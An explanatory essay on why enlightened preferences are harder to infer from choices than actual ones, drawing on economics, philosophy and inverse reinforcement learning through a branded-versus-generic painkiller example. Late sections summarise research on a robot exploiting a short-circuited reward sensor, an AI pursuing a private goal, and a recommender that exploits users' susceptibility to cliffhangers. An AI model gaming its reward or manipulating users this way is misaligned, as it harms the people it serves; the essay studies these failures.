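# Inferring enlightened preferences from choices: why it is harder than inferring actual ones, and what it requires

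## What is an enlightened preference, and how does it differ from what a choice reveals?

An enlightened preference is what a person would want if she were better informed and made no errors of reasoning. Economists, philosophers, political scientists and AI researchers use some version of the idea, under names such as informed, ideal, true, purified, normative or welfare preferences. Many of them want to infer these preferences from people's choices. But people choose with the knowledge and habits they happen to have, so their choices are at best indirect evidence of their enlightened preferences.

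Suppose a shopper with a headache can buy a branded painkiller for $6 or a generic with the same active ingredient for $3. She doesn't know that the active ingredient is the same, and she buys the branded one. What does her choice show about what she wants, and what would she want if she knew?

### What the purchase reveals

Choice data record which option a person took, from which set of options, and under what conditions. In the simplest version, each record is a pair (A, a), where A is the set of available options and a is the one the person took. *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference* (Rubinstein and Salant, 2008) describes this version as the usual one in economic theory. For the shopper, A contains the branded box at $6, the generic at $3, and buying nothing, and a is the branded box.

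Economists infer preferences from such a record using an idea that Paul Samuelson introduced in 1938. If a consumer buys one bundle of goods when she could have afforded another, she reveals that she prefers the first. A revealed preference is the ranking an observer infers from choices by assuming that people choose what they prefer. The shopper could have had the generic and $3 in change. By Samuelson's principle she prefers the branded box to that combination, so having the branded tablets instead of the generic ones must be worth at least $3 to her, though the record doesn't show why.

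A single purchase always fits some ranking of the options, but a long series of purchases may not. Theorists test for this using c(A), the option a person chooses from the set A. Her choices pass if c(A) = c(B) whenever A is a smaller set drawn from B that still contains c(B). For example, if she picks the branded box from a shelf of five painkillers, she must still pick it after the pharmacist removes three of the others. If her choices pass for every possible set, she chooses exactly as if she were taking the top option in some fixed ranking.

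Rubinstein and Salant call that ranking her behavioural preferences, and they distinguish it from her mental preferences, meaning her attitude to the options themselves. They see no reason in principle why the two should be identical, though standard economics treats them that way. In their example, someone receives the files of two candidates, A and B, in an alphabetical pile. He ignores their contents and takes A because he prefers the top of a pile to the bottom. An observer wrongly concludes that he thinks A is the better candidate. The shopper may likewise have chosen a box because it was at eye level.

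### Actual preferences and frames

An actual preference is a person's current ranking of options, given whatever information and reasoning she has. If the shopper just reached for the nearest box, her revealed preference for the brand may correspond to no actual preference. But if she looked at both boxes, believed the branded tablets were stronger, and thought the extra strength well worth $3, an observer would be right to infer that she prefers the brand. She prefers it because she falsely believes its tablets are stronger.

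A frame is a feature of the choice situation, such as the position of a box on a shelf, that can change the choice but that the analyst judges irrelevant to how good the options are. Salant and Rubinstein (2008) describe a person as choosing from a pair (A, f), where A is the set of options and f is the frame. Their examples of frames include the order of candidates on a ballot, an online shop's default product, and a casino table on the front page of a holiday catalogue.

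Frames can have a large effect on what people choose. *How Are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008) reports on four companies that changed the default in their retirement savings plans. When employees had to sign up, between 25% and 43% were in the plan six months after joining the firm. When the company enrolled them automatically and let them opt out, the figure was 86% to 96%. Employees were free to be in or out of the plan under either rule. An observer who ignored the default would conclude from the first figures that most workers did not want to save through the plan, and from the second that nearly all did.

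Deciding what counts as a frame takes judgement, though. Salant and Rubinstein warn that a modeller should not treat extra information in a choice situation as a frame if it is relevant to a rational chooser. Shelf height is easy to classify, but the brand name on the box is harder. Beshears and colleagues point out that if people feel good drinking Coke from a Coke bottle, buying it may not be a mistake, even if they prefer Pepsi in a blind taste test. They are more inclined to suspect a mistake when investors pay high fees for a well-marketed index fund, since the underlying fund is a commodity.

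A painkiller may be more like the Coke than the fund, since a shopper who pays for the brand name may be getting something for her money. *Nocebo in Biosimilars and Generics in Neurology*, a systematic review from 2019, covers two small experiments on this. In one, 30 healthy volunteers received painful heat on the arm and then a placebo tablet that they believed was either brand-name aspirin or a generic version. Pain ratings fell after the "aspirin" but did not change after the "generic". In the other, 87 students in Auckland with frequent headaches took either ibuprofen or a placebo. The placebo relieved pain about as well as the ibuprofen when it had a brand-name label, but did significantly worse when it had a generic one. Both comparisons depend on tablets with no drug in them, so they don't show how much a name adds to a real painkiller.

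### Definitions of an enlightened preference

An enlightened preference is the ranking a person would have if her information and reasoning were improved in a specified way. The best-known definitions specify different improvements.

In his 1982 essay *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour*, the economist John Harsanyi distinguished a person's manifest preferences from his true ones. Manifest preferences are those shown in his behaviour, including any that rest on factual mistakes, careless logic or strong emotions of the moment. True preferences are those he would have if he knew all the relevant facts, always reasoned with the greatest possible care, and were in the state of mind most favourable to rational choice. The last condition matters because a shopper who knows that two boxes contain the same ingredients may still grab the familiar one if her head is pounding.

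Harsanyi needed the distinction because he held two views that seem to conflict. He thought that only a person's own wants can settle what is good for that person, a principle he called preference autonomy. He also thought that people sometimes want things that are bad for them. He reconciled the two by saying that such wants conflict with the person's own preferences at some deeper level, so the standard for correcting her is still her own.

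A decade later Harsanyi, in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, switched to the term "informed preferences" and a shorter definition: what a person would prefer if he had all relevant information and made full use of it. His example is close to the shopper's. Ron has pneumonia and asks for medicine B because he believes it is the best treatment, but B would do almost nothing for him and he needs medicine A. His informed preference is therefore for A, although his actual preference is for B. Harsanyi added that the preference must be genuine, which excludes a compulsive hand-washer's urge to wash again and a taste that someone has talked himself into because it is fashionable. An informed preference may still differ from what a doctor might recommend. Harsanyi notes that Freud refused strong painkillers in his last illness because he would rather think in torment than lose the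 ability to think clearly. He also acknowledged that informed preferences are theoretical constructs, which nobody can observe directly.

In *Moral Realism*, the philosopher Peter Railton (1986) imagines an actual person, A, and a version of him, A+, who has unlimited powers of thought and imagination, complete knowledge of his own body, mind, history and circumstances, and a faultless ability to find means to his ends. Railton changes the question from what A+ wants for himself to what A+ would want A to want if A+ were to find himself in A's position. In Railton's example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie is dehydrated, though he can't tell, and milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus knows this, and knows how much Lonnie would dislike drinking clear fluids, but would still want him to want them.

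The advisor is needed because knowing everything changes what a person needs. A+ already has all the information, so he has no use for more, but he might very much want A to get some. In the pharmacy, a fully informed shopper has no wish to read the small print on the boxes, but she could well want her actual self to read it.

More recently, Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, sorts theories that equate a person's welfare with the satisfaction of her preferences by the kind of preference they count. Actual preferences are those people happen to have in a given situation. Informed preferences are those they can form from accurate information and considered judgement. Ideal preferences are those they would have with complete information and unlimited cognitive abilities. Fumagalli classes Harsanyi's 1982 definition as "ideal". Harsanyi's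 later "informed preferences" seem to belong there too, despite the name, since they too require all the relevant facts.

Both informed and ideal preferences have to meet an information condition and a consistency condition. The information condition concerns how far a preference rests on accurate information about the options and the person's circumstances. The consistency condition concerns how well her preferences fit together. For instance, they should be transitive, so if she prefers the brand to the generic and the generic to a herbal tea, she should prefer the brand to the tea. Ideal preferences must satisfy both conditions completely, while informed preferences need only satisfy them to some degree, which Fumagalli allows to vary with the person and the choice. A pharmacist could therefore bring the shopper to an informed preference by pointing at the list of ingredients, but her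 ideal preference would require a complete account of the pharmacology and of her own nervous system.

Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, traces how the requirements pile up once philosophers start down this road. They begin with the simple view that whatever I desire is good for me. That fails for someone who wants a strong drug and has no idea of its long-term effects, so they add full information about the thing desired and its consequences. But she might have wanted something else more, so she needs information about the alternatives as well. She has to be able to understand it all. She may even need to have lived through the alternatives, because a person choosing between two films can't know from a description what each would do to her. Then comes rationality in forming desires from all this, and after that Railton's switch to advice. (Whether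 anyone could meet the whole list at once is a matter of dispute.)

If the shopper goes through a list like this, the answer changes more than once. If she learns only that the two boxes contain the same active ingredient, she will probably want the generic. Once she also learns about the placebo experiments, she might sensibly go back to the brand if she expects the name to ease her headache and thinks the extra relief is worth $3. After trying both products on a dozen headaches, she may find she can't tell them apart.

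Harsanyi's and Railton's definitions can lead to different answers even when the facts are fixed. Suppose that the brand name adds relief only for people who believe that branded tablets are stronger. A shopper with all the facts no longer believes this, so she gets nothing from the name and prefers the generic, which makes the generic her informed preference by Harsanyi's definition. Railton's advisor doesn't believe it either, but is considering the actual shopper, who does and who gets more relief from the $6 box. If the relief is worth the money, the advisor could want her to keep wanting the brand. Whether the shopper's enlightened preference is for the generic therefore depends on which improvement is meant.

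### What people want enlightened preferences for

One use of enlightened preferences is to judge policies. Economists assessing a policy nearly always assume that people choose what serves their interests. Beshears and colleagues contrast a case where this is harmless, a ten-year-old picking chocolate ice cream over vanilla, with that of a worker who puts all her retirement savings into her employer's stock. In surveys, workers on average rate such stock as less risky than a diversified fund, so her choice probably partly reflects confusion about risk. An official who assumed the choice served her interests would see no reason to change the savings plan's rules, but one who asked what she would choose if she understood the risk might see a strong reason.

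Political scientists have a similar reason to ask what the public would favour if it knew more. A poll on a tax or a treaty records what people favour given what they know about it, which may be very little.

In AI, people have hoped to use enlightened preferences as a machine's goal. A post on the forum LessWrong, which crazy88 and a co-author updated in May 2013, considers someone who wants to drink from a glass because she thinks it holds water, when it actually holds bleach. The post relates such cases to "coherent extrapolated volition", the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal that a powerful AI should start from what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and had grown up farther together. This goes a good deal further than Harsanyi did, since it improves people's characters and shared history as well as their knowledge.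 The purpose also differs from Railton's. He was saying what a person's good consists in, whereas the post treats extrapolating a person's wishes as a way for an AI to find out, accurately enough, what is of value to her.

A commenter beneath the post suggests a procedure. The AI builds an accurate model of how the person makes decisions, separates what she ultimately values from what she believes about the world, replaces her beliefs with its own better ones, and runs the model again. The model, which had predicted that she would drink the bleach, now predicts that she would choose water. The procedure depends on separating her values from her beliefs correctly, but her reaching for the glass looks the same whether she mistakes the bleach for water or knows it is bleach and wants it.

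## Why is it harder to infer enlightened preferences than actual ones?

An observer can predict whether the woman will reach for the glass again without knowing why she reached for it the first time. But to infer what she would do if she knew it held bleach, the observer has to know her reason. Much of the extra difficulty of inferring enlightened preferences comes from this requirement. Even the actual preferences of someone who makes no mistakes are hard to recover from choices, and the same obstacles apply to enlightened ones.

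### Choices by someone who makes no mistakes

Suppose a customer can buy a branded painkiller for $6, buy the generic for $3, or buy nothing. He knows everything relevant about these options and always takes the one he likes best. Leaving out ties, he could rank the three options in six ways. If he takes the brand, two of those rankings remain possible, because his choice doesn't show whether he prefers the generic to buying nothing. Manski and Sheshinski (2023), in *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality*, trace this point back to Samuelson.

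To learn the rest of his ranking, the observer has to watch him choose from smaller sets. If he chooses consistently, his choices from pairs are enough, since they can't form a cycle. Three options make three pairs, but twenty make 190.

Nobody watches one customer choose between the painkillers in each of 190 pairs, so economists usually pool the choices of many people. Suppose 50% of a pharmacy's customers buy the brand, 30% buy the generic and 20% buy nothing, and then the brand goes out of stock. Those who chose the generic will still buy it, and those who chose nothing will still buy nothing. The other half could do either, so the generic's share could be anywhere from 30% to 80%. *Random Utility Model with Endogenously Assigned Menus* (2026) recounts how the econometrician Charles Manski showed in 2007 that observed choices put bounds of this kind on choices from unobserved sets. According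 to *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020), he assumed nothing about the form of people's utilities and required only that their preferences be independent of the sets they face.

Pooled choices can also fail a consistency test. If everyone has a fixed ranking, the market shares must match what some mixture of rankings would produce. No mixture could explain the brand's share rising when the pharmacist adds a third painkiller to the shelf. Passing the test doesn't show that people know what they are buying, though, because a shopper who always picks the brand out of the same false belief is also consistent.

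### The softmax rule

Real customers don't make the same choice every time. The usual way to allow for this is the softmax rule, which economists call the multinomial logit:

P(a) = exp(u(a)/σ) / Σ_b exp(u(b)/σ)

Here P(a) is the probability of choosing option a, u(a) is its value to the person, the sum runs over all available options b, and σ measures how noisy the choices are. Suppose that, after allowing for the price, the brand is worth $1 more to a customer than the generic, and he always buys one or the other. He buys the brand 98% of the time if σ is 25 cents, 73% if σ is $1, and only 52% if σ is $10.

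An analyst can use the rule in reverse to infer values from choice probabilities. The logarithm of the ratio of two choice probabilities equals the difference in value divided by σ, so a 73% share means the difference equals σ. The analyst can then use price changes to measure σ in dollars. But this method reveals only differences in value, because adding $10 to the value of every option leaves the probabilities unchanged.

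The rule is compatible with different sources of noise. Economists commonly assume that the customer knows what he wants on each occasion, but that the analyst can't see everything that affects it, such as how bad today's headache is. Manski and Sheshinski instead consider people who misjudge their own utility, and the same rule follows if these people's errors have a suitable distribution.

Both interpretations of the noise fit the same purchases, but they give different values for letting the customer choose. For the customer with σ at $1, always getting the brand is worth $1 more on average than always getting the generic. If the noise reflects real changes in what suits him, choosing for himself is worth about $1.31 more on average than always getting the generic, because he takes the generic on the days when it is better for him. If the noise is error, choosing for himself is worth only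 73 cents more, because he picks the generic by mistake 27% of the time.

### What researchers must assume when choices have later effects

Many choices also affect what happens next. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey two fields that try to infer preferences from such choices. One is a branch of econometrics. The other, inverse reinforcement learning, is a family of machine-learning methods that infer a reward function, meaning a numerical statement of how much someone values each outcome or action. Both fields generally assume that people choose well given their beliefs, and both use the softmax rule, with u(a) replaced by

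Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + β Σ p(s'|s,a) V(s')

In this formula, s is the person's present situation, r is the immediate reward, and p is the probability she assigns to each next situation s' if she takes action a. V is the value of being in that next situation and choosing well from then on. The discount factor β, between 0 and 1, is the weight she gives to the next period.

Economists call a quantity identified if unlimited data of a given kind, together with stated assumptions, would leave only one possible value for it. Rewards, beliefs and the discount factor are not identified from choices alone. For example, a person either has a headache or doesn't, and either takes a tablet or doesn't. Unlimited data on his choices would give us only two numbers, the probability that he takes a tablet when he has a headache and the probability that he takes one when he doesn't. But there are nine unknowns: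 four rewards, four beliefs about what happens next, and the discount factor.

Researchers therefore fix most of these in advance. They commonly assume that people's beliefs match the true probabilities (rational expectations). They often take the discount factor as known. They may also assume they know the reward of one "anchor" action in each situation, for example that doing nothing is worth zero. The remaining rewards then follow exactly. Rawat and Rust call the anchor assumption "far from innocuous", because a wrong anchor produces wrong rewards that still fit the observed behaviour perfectly.

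For any function h of the situation, the reward function

r'(s,a) = r(s,a) + β Σ p(s'|s,a) h(s') − h(s)

leads to exactly the same behaviour as r. An action that leads somewhere with a high h earns a bonus now, and the person pays it back on arrival. So one reward function might give a man credit for being free of pain an hour from now, while another gives him credit for swallowing the tablet. They can predict the same behaviour as long as tablets work. If he learns that the tablets have become useless, the first predicts that he'll stop taking them and the second that he'll carry on.

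Rawat and Rust describe an example of this from robotics. Justin Fu and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged "ant" with a method that did not separate its goal from the mechanics of its body. The ant failed completely once the researchers disabled two of its legs. A second method, which tried to separate the two, recovered a reward that let the ant learn a new way to crawl.

In theory, watching the same person in two sufficiently different environments can identify their rewards up to a constant. Knowing the rewards can also help identify beliefs. One study of professional tennis assumed that servers want to win, then estimated what they believed about their chances with different serves. We can't start from a similar assumption about the painkiller shopper, because what the shopper wants is what we are trying to infer.

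### Beliefs and tastes

Two shoppers will each pay up to $5 extra for a branded painkiller over the generic. A thinks the brand works better, and the extra relief she expects is worth $5 to her. B knows that the drugs are the same and simply values having the brand at $5. Then A learns, and B is reminded, that the two boxes contain the same drug.

| Extra price of the brand | A and B now | A once informed | B once informed |
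|---|---|---|---|
| $3.00 | brand | generic | brand |
| $4.50 | brand | generic | brand |
| $5.50 | generic | generic | generic |

Before they get the information, A and B make the same choice at every price. Afterwards, A would pay nothing extra for the brand, while B would still pay up to $5 extra. If the pharmacy replaced the $6 brand with the $3 generic, A would save $3 and lose nothing that she would want if informed. B would save $3 but lose something worth $5 to her. A pharmacist who knows only that both women buy the brand can't tell whom the change would help.

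In between there are endless other cases. Let w be the most a shopper will pay extra for the brand, g how much more likely she thinks it is to cure her headache, v what a cure is worth to her, and t what she would pay for the brand name itself. Then

w = v × g + t

Shopper A might value a cure at $10 and think the brand 50 percentage points more likely to work, which accounts for the full $5 and leaves t at zero. Shopper B thinks the brand no more likely to work, so g is zero, but likes the name enough to pay $5 for it, so t is $5. A third shopper might value a cure at $10, think the brand 30 points more likely to work, and like the name enough to pay $2 for it. She also pays up to $5 now, but would pay $2 once informed. Purchases at different prices can reveal w, but the informed preference depends on t.

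Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, observed that the same choices may be consistent with many combinations of preferences and expectations, and recommended that economists measure people's expectations directly, as probabilities. If B, when asked, reports that she sees no difference in effectiveness, her whole $5 must be for the name. But if A reports a 50-point difference, the researcher still has to find out how much she values a cure, perhaps from what she pays for another drug whose odds of working she knows.

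Gualdani and Sinha (2020), in *Identification and Inference in Discrete Choice Models with Imperfect Information*, mention generic and branded drugs as a case where this problem arises, but their data come from the UK general election of June 2017. In their model, voters know how far they are from each party on a few popular issues but may not know much about the candidates' qualities or the parties' views on more technical matters.

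Gualdani and Sinha estimated voters' preferences three times. They first assumed that voters were fully informed about these other matters, then that they were completely uninformed, and finally made no assumption about how much voters had learned. In the third version, they kept every set of preferences for which some pattern of information could have led people to vote as they did. Several conclusions from the first two versions no longer clearly held. In simulations, where they knew the true preferences, a wrong assumption about people's information could produce estimates far from the truth.

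They also simulated the election with perfectly informed voters. Fewer people abstained, and the Conservatives and Labour both did worse. They are unusually cautious about what voters know, but they still assume that voters start from a common family of prior beliefs, update them correctly and then vote for what they expect to be best.

### Checking the answer

A researcher can test a model of actual preferences by holding back some of the choices and seeing whether the model predicts them. Rawat and Rust mention a 2008 model of taxi drivers in Pittsburgh that correctly predicted nearly 80% of the routes its makers had held back. They also cite economists who estimated a model from a field experiment's control group and accurately predicted how the treatment group would change its behaviour. These results are good reasons to think that inferring actual preferences can work well enough to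 be useful.

There is usually no such test for enlightened preferences, because the choices never happened. Nobody reran the 2017 election with perfectly informed voters, for example. Success in predicting ordinary choices doesn't help much. Suppose a model treats both A and B as having a $5 taste for the brand. It will correctly predict every purchase they make at every price but be wrong about what A would want if she knew. More data on purchases by uninformed shoppers wouldn't expose the error.

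*Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification* points out that most machine-learning methods aim at predictive accuracy, although a researcher may care about something else inside the model, such as how much smoking contributes in a model that predicts cancer. A company that predicts painkiller sales needs only w, and its model can get w right with the wrong split between v × g and t.

Inferring preferences is harder when the aim is to improve on people's choices. Suppose a model recommends a route that Pittsburgh's taxi drivers never take. The drivers may not know about a new bypass, or they may know that it floods. Comparing the recommendation with their actual routes would count it as an error in both cases. In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argues that anyone who wants to improve on people's decisions needs some way to tell what is good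 in them from what is bad. He urges researchers who hope to use inferred goals to control AI to study how people make mistakes and what it takes to find a policy better than the one being learned from.

Researchers can sometimes give people the missing information and watch what they choose. This supplies some of the missing choices, but only for the facts the researchers provide and the people who take part.

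### Attention, reasoning and changing wants

Choices can mislead when people overlook options, as well as when they hold false beliefs. A shopper whose informed preference is for the generic may buy the brand because she never noticed the generic on the bottom shelf. *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences* (2019) deals with people who choose the best of the options they consider, when the analyst can't see which those were. Without strong restrictions on what people consider, many different preferences generally fit the same choices. If the analyst assumes only that the shopper considered at least two of the three options, he can conclude at most that the brand isn't her last choice.

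She may also have noticed both boxes, read the labels, and still reasoned badly. Manski and Sheshinski think that identification gets qualitatively harder once people can fail to choose what is best for them. They summarise a result that Manski published in 1997. Suppose that treatment A would work for 60% of patients and treatment B for 50%, and that patients choose for themselves. If everyone chooses as well as possible, treatment succeeds for every patient whom at least one of the two would help, which could be all patients. If everyone chooses as badly as possible, it succeeds only for patients whom both would help, which could be as few as 10%. So even if we know exactly what share of patients each treatment would help, the success rate when patients choose for themselves could be anywhere from 10% to 100%.

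Rawat and Rust find relatively little research on inferring the rewards of people who reason imperfectly, or on whether their poor choices come from false beliefs or from an inability to work out the best action. They note that AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, beats every human player, which is hard to reconcile with the assumption that people optimise perfectly. It is also a problem if an analyst doesn't know how a person errs, because many combinations of wants and errors can produce the same behaviour.

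Information may also change what people want. The calculation for A assumed that learning the truth would change g to zero and leave v and t alone. But she might be annoyed at having paid extra for years and come to dislike the brand, and then she would buy it only at a discount. B might feel silly. Gualdani and Sinha's simulation of an informed electorate likewise changes what voters know and keeps their estimated preferences fixed. This assumption is a reasonable place to start, but choices people made before they had the information can't show whether it is true.

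### Predicting an agent in new conditions

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) prove general results about what an agent's past behaviour shows about its choices in new conditions. They have AI systems in mind, and their main results rest on generous assumptions: the agent maximises its expected utility, observers can see how much utility it gets, and its beliefs about the effects of its actions are correct in the environment where it was observed.

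In an example from Bellot and colleagues, an AI chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1. Patients' blood pressure takes one of two values, and 40% of patients have the first. Among these patients, treatment 1 always works and treatment 0 works half the time. Doctors now want to use the AI for patients on a second drug, which gives everyone the first value. Treatment 1 may not be better for them, because patients who have this blood pressure naturally may differ from those in whom a drug produces it. Two models of the world that the AI might have learned both fit all the data. In one, treatment 1 would work for 80% of patients on the second drug and treatment 0 for 20%. In the other, treatment 1 would work for 40% and treatment 0 for 80%, so an observer can't tell which treatment the AI would choose.

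Their first theorem gives the exact condition for ruling out an action after a change like this, which fixes a variable at a known value. Another action must be better even when the observer assumes the worst about it and the best about the one he wants to exclude. In the example, treatment 1 works for the 40% of patients who already had the relevant blood pressure and, at worst, for no one else, so its success rate could be as low as 40%. Treatment 0 works for half of that group and, at best, for everyone else, so its success rate could be as high as 80%. Since 40% is less than 80%, the observer can't exclude treatment 0, and he can't exclude treatment 1 either. If 90% of patients had already had the relevant blood pressure, he would have had to guess about only 10%, and a clear difference between the treatments could have let him exclude the worse one.

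Bellot and colleagues prove that if the AI learns that something has changed and observers have no idea how it changed, the observers can't rule out any action, whatever data they have. Bellot and colleagues also consider an AI that pursues a private goal instead of the one observers measure. Observers can infer nothing about this AI's choices in the new conditions unless they assume some relation between the two goals.

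Becoming better informed is also a change of conditions, although these theorems aren't about enlightened preferences. With shoppers, the observer starts from a worse position, because some of the shoppers' beliefs are false and nobody can see how much utility they get from a brand name. It also matters how precisely someone describes the improvement. With enough other evidence, an analyst might be able to predict the effect of a definite change, such as "she learns that the boxes contain the same drug". "She becomes fully informed" is closer to the case in which no prediction follows.

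### Manski's doubts

Manski doubts that revealed-preference analysis can identify even actual preferences. After studying what people's working hours reveal about how they value income and leisure, he concluded in 2014 that "we lack the knowledge of preferences necessary to credibly evaluate income tax policies". In *What is the general Welfare?* (2025), he still doesn't expect much progress from such analysis, and thinks learning what people want for others would be even harder. The difficulty, as Manski and Mullahy (2026) explain in *Utilitarian or Quantile-Welfare Evaluation of Social Welfare?*, is that assumptions strong enough to give a single answer are unrealistic, while credible ones commonly leave a large range of possible preferences.

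Rawat and Rust are somewhat more hopeful. They agree that predictions depend on assumptions that are hard to verify, but they cite work showing that some predictions are the same under every reward function that fits the data, so an economist can make them without knowing which one is right. For example, an economist can predict how A and B will respond to a higher price, because every split of the $5 gives the same prediction. But the splits give different predictions of how they will respond to the truth about the drug, ranging from paying nothing extra to paying the full $5.

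Manski and Mullahy would rather ask people what they would choose in hypothetical situations, since a survey can present choices that never arise in real life. For the painkillers, a researcher could ask, "If you knew that both boxes contained the same drug, how much extra would you pay for the brand?" If A and B predict their own behaviour correctly, A will answer $0 and B $5, which no record of their purchases could have revealed. But Manski and Mullahy warn that surveys usually leave out some of the information people would have when making the real choice, so their answers may differ from what they would do.

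## Can behaviour alone separate what people want from the mistakes they make?

Asking people what they would do if they knew more helps only if they answer honestly and can predict their own behaviour. Economists who infer preferences from purchases also have to make assumptions about people, usually that customers choose what they like best given what they believe. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that an observer who assumes nothing about how well people reason can't rule out any account of what they want, even if he knows exactly what they would do in every situation.

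### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann treat a person as a pair (p, R). R is her reward function, which gives each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1. The planner, p, is the process, rational or not, that turns what she wants into what she does. It includes her skill at reasoning, along with her false beliefs, forgetfulness and biases. Together they produce her policy π, a complete list of what she does in each situation:

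p(R) = π

Any pair that satisfies this equation is compatible with her behaviour.

A shopper buys the branded painkiller because she doesn't know that the generic contains the same drug. On the natural account, R assigns value to relief and to saving money, while p contains the false belief. If we could correct the false belief in p and leave R unchanged, she would buy the generic. In this notation, finding her enlightened preference means learning enough about R to work out what a better planner would choose given R.

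A real observer sees only a few entries in π, the list of what a person would do in each situation. Armstrong and Mindermann assume an observer who has the whole list, including the entries for situations that never arise, and who fully knows how her actions affect the world. He can already predict everything she would do, so if he still doesn't know what she wants, watching her for longer won't help.

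### Any reward function fits any behaviour

The first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, some planner p gives p(R) = π. To prove it, let p be the planner that returns π for every reward function. Then p(R) = π.

Conversely, any planner that can produce π does so for some reward function, by the same theorem. Behaviour therefore rules out no reward functions, and it rules out only planners that could never produce it.

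For example, a shopper faces a single choice between buying the brand and buying the generic, and she buys the brand. Each row of this table gives a possible explanation for her purchase.

| How she plans | Reward for brand | Reward for generic | What she buys | What would be best for her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the action with the highest reward | 1 | 0 | brand | brand |
| Buys the brand whatever the rewards | 0 | 0 | brand | either |
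| Takes the action with the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | brand | generic |

Armstrong and Mindermann show how to build these accounts for any policy, however complicated. An account that treats someone as rational can assign a reward of 1 to whatever she does in each situation and 0 to everything else. Reversing both the rewards and the planner makes her perverse but predicts the same behaviour, because the two reversals cancel out. They call such accounts degenerate.

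Two accounts of a choice can attribute opposite preferences to a person and both be believable, unlike the account in which the shopper always buys what she likes least. Their example is from poker. Alice has a full house, and Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens, which is unlikely, though he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls instead of folding. She may want the money and think the odds favour her. Or she may be attracted to Bob, hope to flatter him by letting him win big, and take his confidence as a sign that he has the tens. The two reward functions are exact opposites for this hand, and under either one Alice acts sensibly given her estimate of Bob's cards.

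Seeing the shopper buy the brand doesn't reveal whether she prefers it unless we also assume something about how she chooses. Suppose she prefers either the brand or the generic, and has one of four planners: she takes what she prefers, takes what she doesn't prefer, always buys the brand, or always buys the generic. That makes eight pairs of preference and planner. Seeing her buy the brand rules out four of them. She prefers the brand in two of the remaining pairs and the generic in the other two. If an observer considered all eight pairs equally likely at first, the probability that she prefers the brand is 50% both before and after the purchase.

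Now suppose that he starts out 90% sure that she takes what she prefers, and gives 5% to each of the fixed habits. The same purchase raises his probability that she prefers the brand from 50% to 95%. The whole difference comes from what he assumed about her planner. In general,

P(π|R) = Σ_p P(π|R, p) P(p)

so he can't calculate how well a reward function explains her behaviour without P(p), the probability he gives each planner in advance.

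Armstrong and Mindermann compare this with David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without a further premise. In their version, behaviour is what is, and the reward function is what ought to be. The comparison is a little loose, because what a person wants seems to be a fact about her. A commenter on the post *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* objects along these lines, saying that they prefer a happy and meaningful life to one of pure agony and that anyone who denies this is factually wrong. That may well be right. The theorem implies only that such a fact, if it exists, doesn't follow from the commenter's behaviour alone.

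### What a wrong guess can cost

An AI that has to act for someone might accept that it can't learn what she wants and try to limit the damage. The second theorem puts a bound on how well it can do. It comes from Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, who studied machines that receive false information about their rewards. Let L(m, R) be the reward lost by following policy m when the true reward function is R, compared with the best policy for R. Then for any policy m,

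max over R of L(m, R) ≥ ½ × max over m′ and R of L(m′, R)

In words, whatever the AI does, its worst possible loss is at least half the largest loss that any policy could suffer.

The shopper's case shows why. Suppose an AI buys painkillers for her, and either the brand is worth 1 to her and the generic 0, or the other way round. If the AI buys the brand with probability q, its expected loss is 1 − q in the first case and q in the second. These add up to 1, so at least one must be ½ or more. The lowest expected loss it can guarantee is therefore ½, which it gets by tossing a coin. The general proof pairs every reward function with its mirror image, under which a policy misses out on whatever it gains under the original. Both fit the observations equally well when errors can take any form.

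Everitt and colleagues illustrate the problem with a house robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and registers the maximum reward. If the robot suspects an error, it could bake cakes instead. But the reward for baking cakes might be the error and the shower reward might be genuine, and the robot cannot tell which without more information.

This is a worst-case bound, so it doesn't mean that every machine will do badly. Everitt and colleagues don't find it surprising, since allowing every possible error leaves no connection between observed and true rewards. They show that richer data can sometimes overcome sensor errors, but that machines designed to correct for errors can still fail badly, even under strong simplifying assumptions.

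Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, simulated a milder case, in which a website recommends one of 1,000 new videos to each user every day. The probability that she watches it to the end is

exp(−Δ_R² − Δ_p²)

where Δ_R measures how far the video is from her tastes and Δ_p how far it is from the tricks that work on her, such as cliffhangers. Tastes and tricks enter the formula in the same way, so swapping the two labels would leave every prediction about her viewing unchanged. But only her tastes affect how much good the video does her.

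A system with information about both chose the video each user was most likely to finish, and users finished about 77% of its choices. Their average score was about −2.4, where zero is how well they would have done by spending the time on something else. A system that chose the video that best matched each user's tastes got only about 46% of its videos watched, but its users scored about +3. A designer with only viewing records couldn't build the second system, because the records don't show which features reflect users' tastes.

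### Why watching more situations doesn't help

More data helps if the observer knows that people choose well. Some ambiguity always remains, but it may be harmless. For instance, doubling every reward leaves the ranking of options unchanged. Ambiguity about whether someone values swallowing a tablet or being free of pain is more serious, but watching them in enough different environments can remove most of it.

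New environments help this observer because he holds the planner fixed and asks which rewards still fit. An observer who knows nothing about the planner can't do that. Suppose the brand's price rises to $9 and the shopper switches to the generic. If she is rational, the observer can add a reward of 1 for buying the generic at that price. If she ignores her rewards, he can add a habit of buying it at that price, and if she is perverse, he can add the same reward with its sign reversed. All three accounts fit her choices as well as they did before.

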